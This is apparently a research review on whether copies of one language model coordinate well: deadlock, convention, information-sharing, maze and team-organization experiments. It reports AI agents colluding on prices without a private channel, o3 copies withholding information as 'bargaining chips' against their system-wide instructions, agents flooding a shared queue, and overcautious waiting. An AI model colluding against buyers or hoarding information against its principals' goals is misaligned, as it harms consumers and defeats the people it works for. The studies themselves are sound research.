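As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that developers add to every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version instructs agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It has each agent check whether it could replace its signal with an equivalent one, or swap two roles that are alike, and choose a different action if so.

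In Cat and Dog, text agents running four models from different companies earned the safe 5 points in every game, whether they played with a copy or with one another. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Showing agents examples of good coordination in other games helped much less. The text reduced failures between copies in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

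However, the text used by Hayler and colleagues can make copies do much worse. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok's score fell from 95.8 points and GPT-5.2's from 82.7, both to exactly 50, because they played safe in every round and never formed a code. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30%, as each copy waited for the other to step onto the bridge. One copy has to cross first, but the choice of which one is arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues accept that their text makes agents too cautious in such games. They prefer this to the damaging failures that result when an agent relies on a convention its partner doesn't share.

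A language model also evolved a text by proposing changes, testing them on programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and keeping the versions that did best. The resulting text is about a third as long as the handwritten one and favours actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have. It improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the handwritten text did. Among other models' programs, it slightly improved mixed pairs but didn't improve pairs from the same model.

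Such a text is itself a means of coordination, but a more specific instruction would usually work better for a team of copies. The sentence "a lit bulb means cat" would give every pair 10 points in Cat and Dog, twice what pairs earn with the general principles.

### Eighteen identical names

Shared habits cause collisions when agents have to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early trial in which 30 agents running the same model began work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a version-control branch (a separate line of work) named "mvp-game-loop".

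The name could hardly have come up so often by chance, since there are endless possible names. Similarly, agents in a writing workshop who were given no subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents in a different trial each had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

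A habit this strong causes collisions but would be too weak to serve as a convention. If each agent picks the favourite name 60% of the time, two agents both pick it only 36% of the time. If a team of 30 had relied on everyone going to "mvp-game-loop" without discussion, 12 members would have gone elsewhere.

Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where contexts differ and some agents run other companies' models. Its examples don't include a group of different models given the same instructions, so they can't show how much of the agreement came from shared weights. Different models might also favour "mvp", since it is a common abbreviation for a first usable version of a product.

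### Philosophers who all reach right

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studied collisions using the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every philosopher picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock. Computer programs deadlock in the same way when each holds a file another one needs.

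A language model plays each philosopher. It can take the left or right fork, put down its forks or wait, and it sees only its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. The prompt gives all the philosophers the same goals: avoid deadlock, eat as often as possible and share fairly. Each condition had 20 games of up to 30 steps, and the same model played every philosopher in a game.

When they acted simultaneously and without messages, three copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of games and five copies in 25%. The study's abstract mentions rates above 95%, but only one condition exceeded that figure, in which three copies could also send messages and deadlocked in every game. Without messages, five copies of Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 55% of games and five copies of Grok 4.1 in 70%.

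In one game, all three philosophers saw that both their forks were free, and each decided to follow a consistent order by taking the right fork first. A consistent order prevents deadlock if the forks are numbered and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered one first, because the philosopher between the last fork and fork 1 then reaches the opposite way from the others. The copies instead chose an order relative to their own seats, so they all reached the same way.

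Without messages, copies of GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when they took turns, because each copy could see what the previous one had done. Claude still failed in 60% of these games and Grok in 25%. Claude was too cautious, choosing to wait in about 36% of its moves, and it often ran out of time as a result.

Letting agents exchange messages sometimes made coordination worse. In the dining philosophers problem with five agents, it raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. Messages arrived one step late, after the sender had acted, and GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time.

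In a revised version, Hasan and BusiReddyGari varied the conditions but always used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most deadlocks.

| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| Five philosophers with the usual prompt | 90% |
| A prompt that leaves out the goal | 100% |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| An instruction to vary the timing of moves at random | 0% |
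| A rule that sets the order of forks by seat number | 0% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Ten philosophers with the usual prompt | 10% |

Players who moved at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of games with five philosophers, so copies with the usual prompt did much worse than chance. Adding one paragraph to the prompt prevented the failures. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the deadlocks come from the rules of interaction around the model. This interpretation is also the most favorable to the sufficiency version, which predicts that the same weights would coordinate without the extra rule. Most of these conditions had only 20 games, though, so a condition with no deadlocks could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

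The 5% result is surprising because identical copies that reason the same way about a partner should choose the same move. But the philosophers had different seat numbers, their output was partly random, and they played for many steps, so an instruction to think about the others may have led some to hold back while others went ahead.

Small variations also explain why larger groups had fewer deadlocks. The task fails only when every copy does the same thing, so a single exception prevents a deadlock. If each copy reaches right 95% of the time, all of them do so together in 86% of cases with three copies, 77% with five and 60% with ten.

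### Too many requests

Agents have less room for error when they share a resource with a fixed capacity, because it fails when too many of them make the same choice. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

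Similar reasoning probably made the flood worse, but competition alone could have caused it. An agent that mainly aims to get its own jobs through has reason to ask more often whatever model the others run, so a group of different models might have flooded the queue too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, and adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

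Mori and Johnson measured overload in a simpler setting based on the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request a unit of a resource. An agent won a point if it made a request when there was enough, or made none when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. The agents saw how many had made requests in recent rounds, but they couldn't communicate and didn't know that the others were language models.

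With four agents and capacity for two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%. If all four agents request with the same probability, tossing a coin also maximizes the expected number of winners, so the models also did poorly at winning.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to the correlated choices that their formula describes, but their measurements don't support this well. When all three agents had the same personality prompt, the correlations between their choices were low. The overloads occurred because the agents requested units too often. If four agents each independently request a unit 75% of the time, they will overload a system with room for two in 74% of rounds.

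Instructions strongly affected how often agents asked for the resource. With three agents and capacity for one, groups overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds when the prompt described them as optimistic, 81% when it described them as trend-followers, 70% as contrarians and 25% as risk-averse. The random benchmark was 25.9%. Many risk-averse agents, however, went very long periods without getting the resource.

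The role of shared weights remains unclear. Mori and Johnson compare groups of larger and smaller models from three companies but don't make clear whether all the agents in a run used the same model. They also warn that personality, randomness and other conditions varied along with model size, so size may not be why the larger models did worse. Copies could still be vulnerable to a shared bias, which the correlation formula leaves out. If a model tends to overestimate spare capacity, every copy will make the same error, and adding copies won't average it away.

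### Matching prices without a private channel

In one of Anthropic's experiments, copies did coordinate without talking. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. Each paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximizing its own profit. In the standard one-round version with identical goods, a seller gains by slightly undercutting its rivals, so competition pushes the price down to cost.

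When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all had the same costs and would all lose from a price war, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

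This counts against the idea that copies always need explicit communication. Shared weights may have helped, since every agent could work out that a price war was bad for all of them and expect its copies to reach the same conclusion. But the sellers could also communicate implicitly through the board. A seller that posted a high price showed the others what it was willing to do, and they could respond by matching it. They also had many rounds to adjust, like the copies of Grok that formed a code in Ad-Hoc Conventions after failing in the single round of Cat and Dog.

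Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that shared weights alone don't produce this kind of cooperation. Its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents could communicate and all adopted the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

Two comparisons could show whether sellers in the pricing game match prices because they run the same model or because they can see each other's prices. Researchers could give sellers that run different models the same public board. If those sellers matched prices just as quickly, shared weights would not be needed to explain the matching. Researchers could also hide the prices from copies of one model and let each see only its own sales. If the copies still settled on the same high price, their common reasoning would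 be the explanation. Anthropic reports neither comparison. The visible prices are the simpler explanation for now, because a seller can match a posted price without knowing how its rival reasons.

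## Experiments in which copies must share information or agree

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game only had to look at one another's prices, but most joint work depends on facts that one agent has and another needs. In the experiments below, the agents can tell each other these facts, and they have a common aim or at least instructions to pursue one. Even so, groups of copies often do much worse than a single agent that has all the facts.

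### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which an agent loses nothing by helping. Ten agents play for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can send as many requests and pieces as it likes, and it keeps a copy of every piece it sends. A completed task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, but every agent's instructions are to maximize the whole system's revenue.

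The best policy is simple. An agent requests every missing piece from the agents that hold it, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it has all four pieces. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, which the researchers use as the ceiling.

All ten agents in each run used the same model. To find out why teams fell short of the ceiling, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents only had to send pieces and submit tasks, so a low score pointed to unwillingness to share. When software answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks, so a low score pointed to inability. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

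| Model | Normal play | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Teams of OpenAI's o3 did a third as well as teams of o3-mini, although o3 is the stronger model. The o3 copies could clearly play the game, since they reached 95% when software answered requests for them. In normal play they answered only about 60% of requests. If a task needs four pieces of information and each arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive only 13% of the time. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did not request everything they needed.

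The agents also wrote private notes each round. A phrase search found talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep what it needed. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send, but the prompt printed in the paper gives instructions on how to "transfer" information without mentioning this. Some of the hoarding may therefore come from a misreading of the rules, although an agent that sent a piece could see that its own list hadn't shrunk. The prompt also displays every agent's revenue.

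"Unwilling" describes o3-mini poorly, though the researchers grouped it with o3. Automating the requests cut its score from 50% to 17%, which should not have happened if the agents' only problem was refusing to share. Its notes also almost never mentioned withholding information. The many automatic requests may have caused a separate problem, for example by burying other messages in the agents' contexts.

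The case of o3 fits poorly with the values-only version of the claim, which predicts that copies will seldom exploit one another for private gain. Copies have the same motives, but a motive can refer to the agent that has it. If each of ten copies has the goal of getting its own tasks finished, the copies have ten different goals. Dai assumes loyalty to one executive, but copies have that loyalty only if the original agent does.

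Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies that left the models' weights unchanged. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to 49% of the ceiling. Dai expected copies not to need this kind of incentive. Spelling out the best policy in three short instructions doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. The third remedy was to hide the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1 mini then completed 25 tasks instead of 12, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer, a drop that could be due to chance.

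The researchers conclude that incentives help models that are unwilling, while instructions help those that are unable. The results for o3 fit this conclusion, but GPT-5 mini, which they also classify as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus.

Doubling the team to 20 agents doubled the ceiling to about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of that ceiling fell to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten, so its share fell to 20%.

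### Facts that only one member holds

The directory in that game showed every agent whom to ask. In many groups, though, a member doesn't know that a colleague holds a decisive fact, and the colleague doesn't know that the others lack it. Social psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are group decisions in which the shared facts favour the wrong option and only one member knows each decisive fact.

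Suppose four agents must choose one of two firms to invest in, and every advantage counts equally.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages that all four agents know | 3 | 1 |
| Advantages that only one agent knows | 0 | 4, one for each agent |
| Advantages that each agent can see at the start | 3 | 2 |
| Advantages that the group knows in total | 3 | 5 |

Each agent starts out preferring A, which is the right conclusion given the facts it has. If all the agents honestly explain their preference by naming advantages of A, no agent mentions a private fact, and the group chooses A unanimously.

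A more open discussion can fail as well. Each agent knows five facts, of which four are common knowledge. Suppose each agent mentions one of its five at random and switches to B only when it has counted more advantages for B than for A. It then needs to hear private facts from two other agents. For at least three of the four to switch, at least three must mention their private facts, and the probability of this is

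4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.7%

The group succeeds 18% of the time if each agent mentions two of its facts, 48% of the time if each mentions three, and every time if each lists everything it knows.

Unlike the copies with the coins, an agent here can't tell which of its facts the others lack, and running the same model doesn't help it find out. Sharing a model might even make the problem worse, because copies that agree on which fact is most important may all bring up the same fact, one they all already have.

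Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks, in which the relevant facts are split among the agents. The tasks concerned hiring, investment and buying property, and each model was tested in 400 episodes. The agents voted after a discussion, and a group succeeded if a majority chose the right option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a correct majority 31% of the time, so even after discussion most of these groups did about as well as chance or worse. Anthropic reports results for each model separately and none for groups that mixed models.

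This is strong evidence against the sufficiency version, since the same model solved the problem easily when one context held all the facts. The Mythos 5 result also shows how much a better model can achieve without any change in organization, though its groups still failed about one time in seven.

A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact doesn't mention it, or because the others hear it and stay with the apparent consensus. Making agents more willing to believe a single dissenting agent would help with the second problem, but Anthropic warns that it would also make them more vulnerable to liars. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. When that scout lied often, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Copies with a common goal can probably trust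 each other more than agents in a mixed group can, because a copy has less reason to lie, though it can still pass on an invented fact that it believes is true.

### Two halves of a maze

Agents that are willing to pool everything still need a common way to describe it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents a text map of the same 6 × 6 maze. Each map hid about half of the squares, but the two together showed them all. The agents had up to 50 turns to find a route, could talk in any form they liked, and had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted the route from the conversation. If the shortest route from start to goal has length a, and the agents' last valid position is a distance b from the goal, the score is

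(a − b) / a

A pair that stops two steps from the goal in a maze with an eight-step route scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up farther from the goal than it started.

The researchers tested 32 models alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and in a pair with a copy. About half solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. Around a third did clearly worse with two half-maps, so they had trouble combining the maps even in a single context. Almost all did worse with a copy than alone with both half-maps. The drop was especially large for small models distilled from bigger ones (trained to imitate them). GPT-4.1 mini, for example, could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it averaged only 0.39. Two copies of o3, which did so badly in the sharing game, averaged 0.88. The agents in the maze have no tasks or revenue of their own to bargain over.

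In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both systems. The second copy reported a wall at (1,2), meaning column 1, row 2. The first read this as row 1, column 2, which its own map correctly showed as clear. It apologized, gave up its own observation and agreed to move down instead, into the real wall.

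The stronger models tended to prevent such mix-ups in their first message. When o3 opened a conversation, it listed every square of its map, stated where the coordinates began and which number came first, and asked about the squares it needed. GPT-4.1 mini explained a few symbols and proposed looking around the starting point. The second agent often imitated the first, which could help or hurt. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 planned one step at a time instead of trying to establish the whole map. The pair averaged 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini opened and 0.77 when o3 did.

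This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a copy of the weaker model then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message gave them a notation. It couldn't have given them a full solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze at that point. Bringing in o3 after two weak copies had started the conversation worked less well, and it helped less the longer they had talked.

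### The cost of dividing a task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this approach to 32 tasks and 11 models. They define the collaboration tax of model M on task T as

tax(M, T) = s_solo(M, T) − s_pair(M, T)

where s_solo is the average score of one agent with the whole problem and s_pair is the average score of two copies with half the information each. Scores run from 0 to 1. For two different models, the first term is the solo score of the better one. If the single agent played perfectly, the tax could never be negative, because that agent could work through both sides of any conversation by itself and reach the same answer. Real models don't play perfectly. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one on constraint puzzles such as scheduling and seating plans, and so did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

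As a control to show where the loss comes from, the researchers gave one agent both halves of the information, in the same incomplete form a pair would receive, and had it combine them alone. The table gives averages over all 11 models.

| Condition | Routes and maps | Relations, such as family trees | Constraint puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole problem | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
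| One agent with both halves | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two copies with one half each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Combining the halves in one context reduced performance by at most 0.05. Dividing them between two contexts reduced it by another 0.10 to 0.27, or 80–86% of the total loss. The model and the facts were the same in the last two rows, so this is the most direct evidence in these studies that shared weights don't replace communication. However, the tasks are program-generated puzzles, and the study covers only pairs.

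Every model lost the most on routes and maps and the least on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss falls steadily as models become more capable, although they rank the models in their chart by the size of the loss itself. Even the best models scored lower with a copy than alone. GPT-5 dropped from 0.99 to 0.93, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 0.95 to 0.87.

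To see how conversations go wrong, the researchers had a language model describe 700 failures and grouped the descriptions. They arrived at four things that successful pairs usually do and failed pairs often omit:

- **Grounding:** the agents state only facts that one of them can actually see.
- **Querying:** at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- **Integration:** an agent writes out the combined picture before proposing an answer.
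- **Re-derivation:** the partner works through the answer before accepting it.

In one run, two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle but never asked each other for clues, and they got one cell out of twelve right. In a maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggested a first step and asked what its partner could see after moving, but the partner then ended the conversation. Two other copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote out a combined map, but one of them proposed a route through a square the map marked as a wall and declared the task finished in the same message, before its partner could check. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported six walls that didn't exist, because it had swapped the rows and columns of its own map.

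About two thirds of failed runs lacked at least two of the four steps, while 13% had all four. A language model labeled which steps were present. Its labels matched those of human experts fairly well for the first three steps but only moderately for the fourth, re-derivation.

To reduce the tax, Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompt, one for each step. Agents had to give a source for every number or position, ask one specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a partner's answer before the conversation could end. Together, the rules removed about 38% of the tax (±14 percentage points). Without the rule about recomputing, they removed only 10%. Dropping the rule about combining facts made almost no difference, although skipping that step had been the best single predictor of failure. Messages became longer, but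 conversations took fewer turns. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the average gain in score was 0.079 in the main results but 0.037 in a later check on conversation length.

### Agreeing on a number

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no facts to combine. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a single number. Every agent heard from all the others in each round, and none preferred one number to another. Some groups included Byzantine agents, a computer science term for participants that may behave in any way, including trying to disrupt the rest.

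In hundreds of simulations, Berdoz and colleagues found that groups often failed to reach a valid agreement even without Byzantine agents, and that larger groups failed more often. The agents rarely settled on an invalid number; in most failed runs, they stalled or ran out of time. The study illustrates this with groups of eight honest agents that all run Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Warning the agents about possible adversaries tended to slow them down further. The study varied model size, group size and the share of Byzantine agents, but not whether the agents ran the same model.

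Honest agents that see the same proposals could agree in one round if they all adopted the lowest number. Adopting the highest or the middle number would work just as well, so the agents must also choose the same rule. Even a strong tendency to use one rule is less reliable in a larger group. If a model uses one rule 90% of the time and a second rule otherwise, four copies all choose the same rule 66% of the time, and eight copies do so only 43% of the time. More rounds don't necessarily help, because two agents that each adopt the other's number still disagree.

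*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tests an agreement rule applied outside the model. Classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm can bring N agents to agreement despite B Byzantine ones if N is at least 3B + 1. Language-model agents failed to agree even when N was well above this minimum. The researchers then passed the agents' proposals through a standard filter that discards the most extreme values. This restored agreement when every agent could hear every other, and improved it in sparser networks that met certain conditions.

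### Whether a shared model helps

Only two of the studies, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Sun and colleagues, also paired different models. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with each of three strong ones. The averages below cover both speaking orders.

| Strong model | Two copies of it | Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
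| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The mixed pairs scored well above the midpoint between the two kinds of same-model pair. A strong agent evidently raises a weak partner's results more than the weak partner lowers the strong agent's. The models differ so much in ability that it is impossible to tell whether running the same model matters. Unlike o3 in the maze, GPT-5 did slightly better when its weaker partner spoke first.

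The maze results allow a fairer comparison of same-model and mixed pairs. Davidson and colleagues ran every pairing within three sets of models, so each model appears equally often in both kinds of pair.

| Set of models | Same-model pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

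Mixed pairs did better than pairs of copies in two sets and worse in one. Strong partners may again have raised the mixed averages, so pairs of models with similar ability are more informative. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 and two copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55, while the two models together averaged 0.58. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, but the two models together averaged only 0.30.

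Some results suggest that related models understand each other more easily. Flash-Lite did much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with a copy of itself, but no better with GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was also a stronger partner. Same-model pairs also had 40% lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs, after adjusting for differences in strength.

Disagreement can be useful. When Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map, Grok 3 mini disputed the claim, and Gemini checked and corrected itself. The copy of Grok 3 that withdrew a correct observation would have done better to defend it. In Sun and colleagues' map and relation tasks, mixed pairs also asked each other for facts more often than pairs of copies did, perhaps because one partner was usually a strong model.

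These comparisons give little support to the weaker version of the claim, that copies need less coordination than a mixed team. Copies had a modest advantage in the games of Hayler and colleagues, but players could not talk in most of them. Shared habits help most when agents have to guess what a partner means. When agents can talk, one clear message about notation can replace a shared habit for any pair of models.

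## Experiments that keep the model and change the organization

In the maze experiments, a single opening message about notation improved the results of two copies of a weak model. If shared weights determined how well copies work together, neither that message nor larger changes to roles, channels or checks should matter much. Researchers can test this prediction by keeping the model and tasks fixed and varying how the agents are organized.

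### Repairs to two teams

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev and MathChat, two of the teams whose transcripts they had annotated. ChatDev ran GPT-4o before and after the changes. They first rewrote the prompts that define ChatDev's roles. Only a superior could now end a conversation, the programmer, reviewer and tester each reported to a technical superior, and the tester had to look for edge cases instead of making generic checks.

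The second repair changed the workflow. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once. In the new version, it repeated them until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. Elsewhere in their paper, Cemri and colleagues describe this repair as an added check on whether the program meets the task's high-level goals. If the repair included both the loop and the check, the result can't show which of them helped.

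In MathChat, the new prompt instructed the assistant to verify its solution in a separate section and to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data, an option the assistant didn't have in the ribbon problem. In the new organization, one agent solved the problem by reasoning, another wrote and ran code, and a third, the verifier, compared their solutions. Only the verifier could end the conversation.

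| Version | ChatDev, complete programs | ChatDev, short exercises | MathChat with GPT-4 | MathChat with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New organization | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

On 32 programs, ChatDev's successes rose from 8 to 11 with the new prompts (9.4 percentage points) and to 13 with the new workflow (15.6 points). Chance could account for differences of that size. The MathChat results are firmer because Cemri and colleagues ran 200 problems six times. With GPT-4o, the new prompt and the three-agent organization each brought a statistically significant improvement. With GPT-4, the new prompt gained five points, but the three-agent organization gained less than one, which was not significant.

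Even with the better workflow, ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 programs. Cemri and colleagues annotated the new runs and found fewer failures of various kinds, but every broad type still occurred. They concluded that reliable teams will need deeper changes to communication, context management and checking. They also found that reorganizing the agents removed more failures than rewriting prompts did in both systems, although MathChat's accuracy was at least as high with the new prompts.

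The gains are evidence against the idea that a model's weights alone determine how well a team performs, but they have two other possible explanations. ChatDev may have improved because repeating work until a superior approves it uses more computing on each program. The new MathChat prompt might have helped a single model working alone just as much. Testing either explanation requires a comparison with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

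### One agent with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on six benchmarks with nine models, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every organization had the same prompts, tools and maximum number of steps, but the members of a team had to divide the steps among themselves, while a single agent could use them all. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organization.

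They tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, all agents exchange messages over several rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents. The table shows average success rates on three of the benchmarks.

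| Organization | Financial analysis | Office tasks | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent team | about 55% | about 56% | 17.0% |
| Centralized team | 63.1% | about 62% | 28.2% |
| Decentralized team | 60.9% | 66.4% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid team | 60.4% | about 62% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides easily. A single agent searched the news, then the company filings, then other sources one at a time, and didn't get far enough with any of them. A centralized team could work on several sources at once. Crafting doesn't divide this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes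 no time and every agent could see the inventory.

The other benchmarks showed smaller effects. On questions that require searching many web pages, decentralized teams did 9% better than a single agent in relative terms and independent teams did 35% worse. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software. On command-line tasks, results ranged from 2% better for independent teams to 19% worse for centralized ones. The last two benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration.

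The same weights produced success rates of 17% to 57% at crafting, depending only on how the researchers organized the agents. Part of this gap comes from the step budget, because each member of a team has fewer steps than a single agent. Kim and colleagues think this leaves too few for complicated tool use. The comparison is therefore a good guide to the best use of a fixed number of steps, but it can make a team look less coherent than it is.

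Independent teams come closest to copies with no structure around them, and they performed worst of all the team types on all three benchmarks in the table and on web research. A defender of the sufficiency version could reply that the test is unfair to copies that can't communicate. Decentralized teams could communicate and had no manager, though their rounds of debate were still a fixed procedure. They did about as well as centralized teams or better on every benchmark in the table, and they beat a single agent on two of the three. A manager therefore seems to add little on these tasks when copies can communicate.

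Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. A single agent that already does well leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. However, this pattern is hard to separate from the type of task. Of the four benchmarks with the largest samples, the two with high single-agent scores, crafting and office tasks, may also be the hardest to divide among agents. The full statistical model explains 37% of the variation in performance. It predicts the best organization more reliably than it predicts scores, and it identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

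They also found that independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause within a run. The teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Centralized teams have an advantage because their orchestrator can catch an agent's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

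Coordination overhead also differed between the teams, despite the equal limit on steps. Kim and colleagues measured it at 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams, relative to a single agent.

A model can apparently be too weak to benefit from extra agents, as well as too strong. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks, using a stronger and a weaker model. Adding agents raised accuracy only if the model was capable enough, cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and systems of intermediate complexity did best. Teams may therefore be most useful when a single copy of the model can handle the parts of a task but not the whole. In every system, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from run to run, which is another reason to be cautious about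 trials as small as ChatDev's.

### Searching together or separately

Some tasks split into parts so easily that copies of a model hardly need to coordinate. Anthropic tried two ways of organizing Claude Mythos Preview agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the first, each agent independently searched an assigned part of the code. In the second, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

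The independent agents found 21 flaws and generated 6.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens, or about three times as many flaws per token. But the independent agents had to stay within core directories, while the coordinating agents could search everywhere, and about half of the flaws they found were outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws per token when only flaws in the core directories are counted.

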